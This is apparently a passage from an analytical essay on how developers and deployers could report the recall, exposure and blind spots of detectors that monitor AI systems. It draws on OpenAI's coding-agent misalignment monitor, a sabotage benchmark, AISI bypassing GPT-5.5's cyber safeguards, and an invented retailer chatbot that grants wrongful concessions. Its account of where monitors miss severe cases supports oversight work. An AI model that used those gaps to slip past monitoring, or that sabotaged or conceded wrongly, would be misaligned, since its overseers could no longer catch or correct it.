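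OpenAI calls the traffic estimates experimental and acknowledges that they are sometimes significantly biased. It found this by comparing GPT-5.4 Thinking's real answers with new answers the same model gave in the same conversations. The two sets should have had similar rates, but sometimes did not. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI describes the estimates mainly as a check for large regressions. They are better suited to that than to calculating residual exposure, because a large increase can be visible even when the exact rate is unknown.

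The GPT-5.5 card is more informative about a monitor for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's internal coding agents. The monitor rates the severity of each case from 0 to 4, and people mainly review those rated 3 or 4. OpenAI reports the monitor's recall on several kinds of test case.

| Test cases | Recall |
|---|---|
| **OAI-repo-sabotage, a sabotage test** | 100.0% |
| **BashArena, a test of coding agents** | 99.1% |
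| **21 real transcripts that staff labelled severity 3** | 97.6% |
| **63 real transcripts that staff labelled borderline severity 3** | 69% |
| **Severity 3 cases of a kind not described to the monitor** | Less than 50% |

In the last three rows, a case counts as caught only if the monitor rated it 3 or higher. A reader who saw only the first three rows would think the monitor catches nearly everything. If the borderline transcripts also count as severe, its recall on the 84 real transcripts falls to 76%.

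The 97.6% figure is also less precise than it looks because it comes from only 21 transcripts. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each, which shows how consistent its ratings are but adds no new cases. The 95% interval runs from about 81% to almost 100%.

For the last row, OpenAI removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions, then ran the monitor on cases from that category. It still rated 95% of severe cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. Under the current process, more than half of severe cases of an unforeseen kind would therefore not reach a human reviewer. OpenAI is developing further stages to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings.

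The card also reports that OpenAI found no new kinds of severe misalignment when it used the monitor to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 Thinking on internal coding work. Given the previous result, the monitor would probably have rated most such cases too low, so their absence among the top ratings is weak evidence that there were none. OpenAI also sorted the flagged cases into recurring patterns, with human review, which may have revealed some that the ratings alone would have hidden.

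### How many agent developers publish safety results

Disclosures as detailed as these are rare. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents, up to 31 December 2025. It found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, no information about third-party testing for 23, and no documented guardrails for nine.

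Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card for the agent itself. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because Qu and colleagues found that the same model can overstep far more often in one agent than in another.

These counts cover only what the researchers could find, so some developers may have tested their agents without publishing the results. Staufer and colleagues gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. The index also doesn't count recall figures separately. A developer could publish safety results without reporting how much its guardrails miss, so fewer than five agents may have a published recall figure.

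Businesses that build their own agents tend to get the least information. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 66% of the safety items on enterprise platforms, compared with 44% for chat products. HubSpot names the protective software used in Breeze, its platform for building business agents, and the company that tested Breeze's security, but the researchers found no account of the test's methods or results. A customer therefore can't tell how often the safeguard fails. Enterprise platforms also tend to offer guardrails as optional modules, which leaves the customer to decide what to check.

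### The contents of a useful report

Pinelo and colleagues, who run a satellite service that looks for underwater waves, propose that developers of any classifier report its performance on a balanced test set, on a test set with the same base rate as real traffic, and in live use. For an improved version of their own classifier, precision was 99.6% on the balanced set, 92.7% at the real base rate, and 79.4% in live use.

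Recall also fell, to 66.9% in live use, below the 80% minimum that Pinelo and colleagues had set. The classifier was worse at telling waves from other patterns in live images, which no one could have learned from the first two figures, however carefully they were measured. Tuning to the final test set does not explain the drop, because the researchers had fixed the threshold in advance and used that set only once.

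A report on a behaviour detector needs more than these three figures, because some cases never reach the detector and some flags come too late. The table lists each item the report should contain and the mistake a reader could make without it.

| Item | Mistake that its absence allows |
|---|---|
| **Definition of the behaviour, and how people labelled it** | Taking recall on open flattery for recall on all sycophancy |
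| **Source and size of the test set** | Treating a collection of cases that somebody noticed as a random sample |
| **Recall, with an interval** | Relying on a difference between two detectors that is due to chance |
| **False alarm rate** | Admiring a recall of 100% from a detector that flags everything |
| **Base rate** | Expecting the precision of a balanced test in ordinary traffic |
| **Threshold, and what counts as a flag** | Applying a test result to a system that runs at a stricter setting |
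| **Coverage** | Forgetting the actions that the detector never receives |
| **Dates and versions** | Applying an old result to a new model or a new detector |
| **Elusion rate from live samples** | Assuming that recall has held up since launch |
| **Expected exposure per period** | Thinking that a low miss rate means few harmful cases |
| **Known blind spots** | Relying on the detector for a kind of case it almost never catches |

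The developer of a detector can supply the definition, the test results and the threshold, and can describe many of the blind spots. But only the deployer can measure the base rate, coverage and exposure, because these depend on where the detector runs and what people use the product for. If a vendor advertises a single recall figure, that is only one part of the report, and customers still have to label some of their own traffic to find out whether the figure holds for them.

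### An invented example

Suppose a furniture retailer uses a chatbot to answer customers. The retailer and all figures in this example are invented. The undesirable behaviour is a wrongful concession, in which the chatbot accepts a customer's false claim about a refund, warranty or delivery.

The chatbot handles 180,000 chats and 20,000 emails a month. An LLM judge checks every chat and holds any flagged reply for an employee to approve or correct, but nothing checks the emails. In September the judge flagged 3,600 chats. The retailer then had people label random samples of the flagged chats, the unflagged chats and the emails.

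| | Conversations | Sample | Wrongful concessions in sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged chats** | 3,600 | 400 | 300 | 2,700 |
| **Unflagged chats** | 176,400 | 3,000 | 15 | 882 |
| **Emails** | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 400 |
| **Total** | 200,000 | 4,400 | 335 | 3,982 |

Employees had mistakenly approved 15 (5%) of the 300 correctly flagged replies. That adds about 135 wrongful concessions a month that took effect despite a correct flag. Residual exposure is therefore 882 + 400 + 135 = 1,417 a month. The retailer's report could look like this.

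| Item | Entry (all invented) |
|---|---|
| **Behaviour and labels** | Wrongful concessions, as judged against the returns policy and order records. Two employees labelled 200 of the same chats independently (kappa 0.74). |
| **Test set before launch** | 400 old chats from complaints and refund audits, half of them with wrongful concessions |
| **Recall before launch** | 88% (95% interval 83–92%) |
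| **Recall on live chats** | 75% (65–85%) |
| **False alarm rate on live chats** | 0.5% |
| **Base rate** | 2.0% of all conversations |
| **Threshold** | A score above 0.7, fixed before the test |
| **Coverage** | 90%, because the judge doesn't check emails |
| **Dates and versions** | Chatbot version 4.2 and judge version 1.3, with live samples from September 2026 |
| **Elusion rate on live chats** | 0.5% (15 of 3,000) |
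| **Residual exposure** | About 1,400 wrongful concessions a month (1,000–2,000) |
| **Known blind spots** | Emails, and false claims made more than ten messages earlier, of which the judge caught 9 of 30 in tests |

Of the 3,982 wrongful concessions, 1,417 (36%) took effect. Readers would have expected about 12% if the retailer had published only its pre-launch recall. The gap arose because the judge's recall was lower on live chats than in the test, the retailer did not run it on emails, and employees approved some of the replies it had correctly flagged.

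The retailer can also use the report to decide what to improve. Extending the judge to emails would prevent about 290 wrongful concessions a month, if the judge and the employees performed as well on emails as on chats. Raising the judge's recall on chats from 75% to 85% would prevent about 330. Extending the judge would therefore prevent nearly as many, although emails make up only a tenth of the conversations, and it is probably easier than raising recall that much.

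With a number, people can also argue about what is acceptable. If the retailer had decided in advance to tolerate at most 1,500 wrongful concessions a month, its best estimate would be within the limit. But the interval extends to about 2,000, so the retailer could not be confident that the true number was within the limit without labelling more chats. If each wrongful concession costs £30 on average, the residual risk is about £43,000 a month.

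### Objections to disclosure

A detailed report could help people who want to get past a detector. A customer who read about the blind spots in a retailer's detector might make a false claim early in a chat, then wait ten messages before asking for the refund. The retailer could avoid this by publishing its overall recall and exposure, and giving the list of blind spots only to auditors and business partners who agree to keep it confidential. Readers of the public version would then have to trust the auditor about the blind spots.

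Secrecy also gives limited protection against skilled attackers, who can find weaknesses by testing the system themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work, and the method succeeded on every malicious request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final ones because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. An auditor's report therefore has to state which version the auditor tested. Otherwise, customers could assume that an outsider had checked the system they are using.

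Deployers have less reason to keep a detector's weaknesses secret when nobody is trying to defeat it. A coding agent that deletes the wrong folder isn't exploiting a published weakness, and its users need to know which actions to check themselves. OpenAI disclosed that its monitor would underrate most of the severe cases of an unfamiliar kind, without describing any case that would get past it.

Privacy is a harder problem, because estimating the elusion rate requires people to read ordinary conversations that no detector has flagged. Some will contain medical or family matters that the user never expected a stranger to read. Removing names and other details reduces the intrusion but can distort the labels. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports an apparent increase in fabricated facts and suspects that its removal of identifying details caused false positives. A grader may treat a fact as invented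 if the passage that supported it is missing.

Developers can instead ask users for permission, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. People who discuss their marriage are probably less willing to share the conversation than people who ask about spreadsheets, and Anthropic's grader flagged sycophancy far more often in conversations about relationships. A developer can check for this by running the detector on everyone's conversations and publishing only the totals. If the flag rate is 4% for users who refused and 2% for users who agreed, the labelled sample underrepresents the kinds of conversation that are flagged most often. Weighting each topic by its share of all traffic would correct part of the difference. Equal flag rates would be reassuring, but the detector could still miss more cases in one group than in the other.

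If each of the retailer's 4,400 labels takes two minutes, labelling takes about 147 hours a month and costs roughly £2,900 at £20 an hour. This is much less than the residual risk of £43,000. The retailer could cut the labelling cost by two-thirds by sampling once a quarter, but it would then notice a decline later. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold would also reduce the number of labels needed.

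A small business can't spread this cost over 200,000 conversations. It could label only its flagged cases, which are few, and use the vendor's recall figure to estimate the misses. The report should make clear that this estimate depends on recall measured on other companies' traffic. Vendors could help by pooling labelled samples from similar customers, with their permission, and publishing recall for each type of use.

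Companies may also worry that an honest report will make them look worse than their competitors. A retailer that publishes a live recall of 75% may lose business to one that advertises 95% on a test set it chose itself, or to one that publishes nothing. Staufer and colleagues conclude from their index that voluntary reporting seems insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary. A common format would at least let buyers see which figures a company has left out. NIST has drafted templates for public-facing AI documentation and accepted comments on them until 16 September 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST plans to revise the draft and submit it to a standards body, which could include live recall and its interval among the standard entries.
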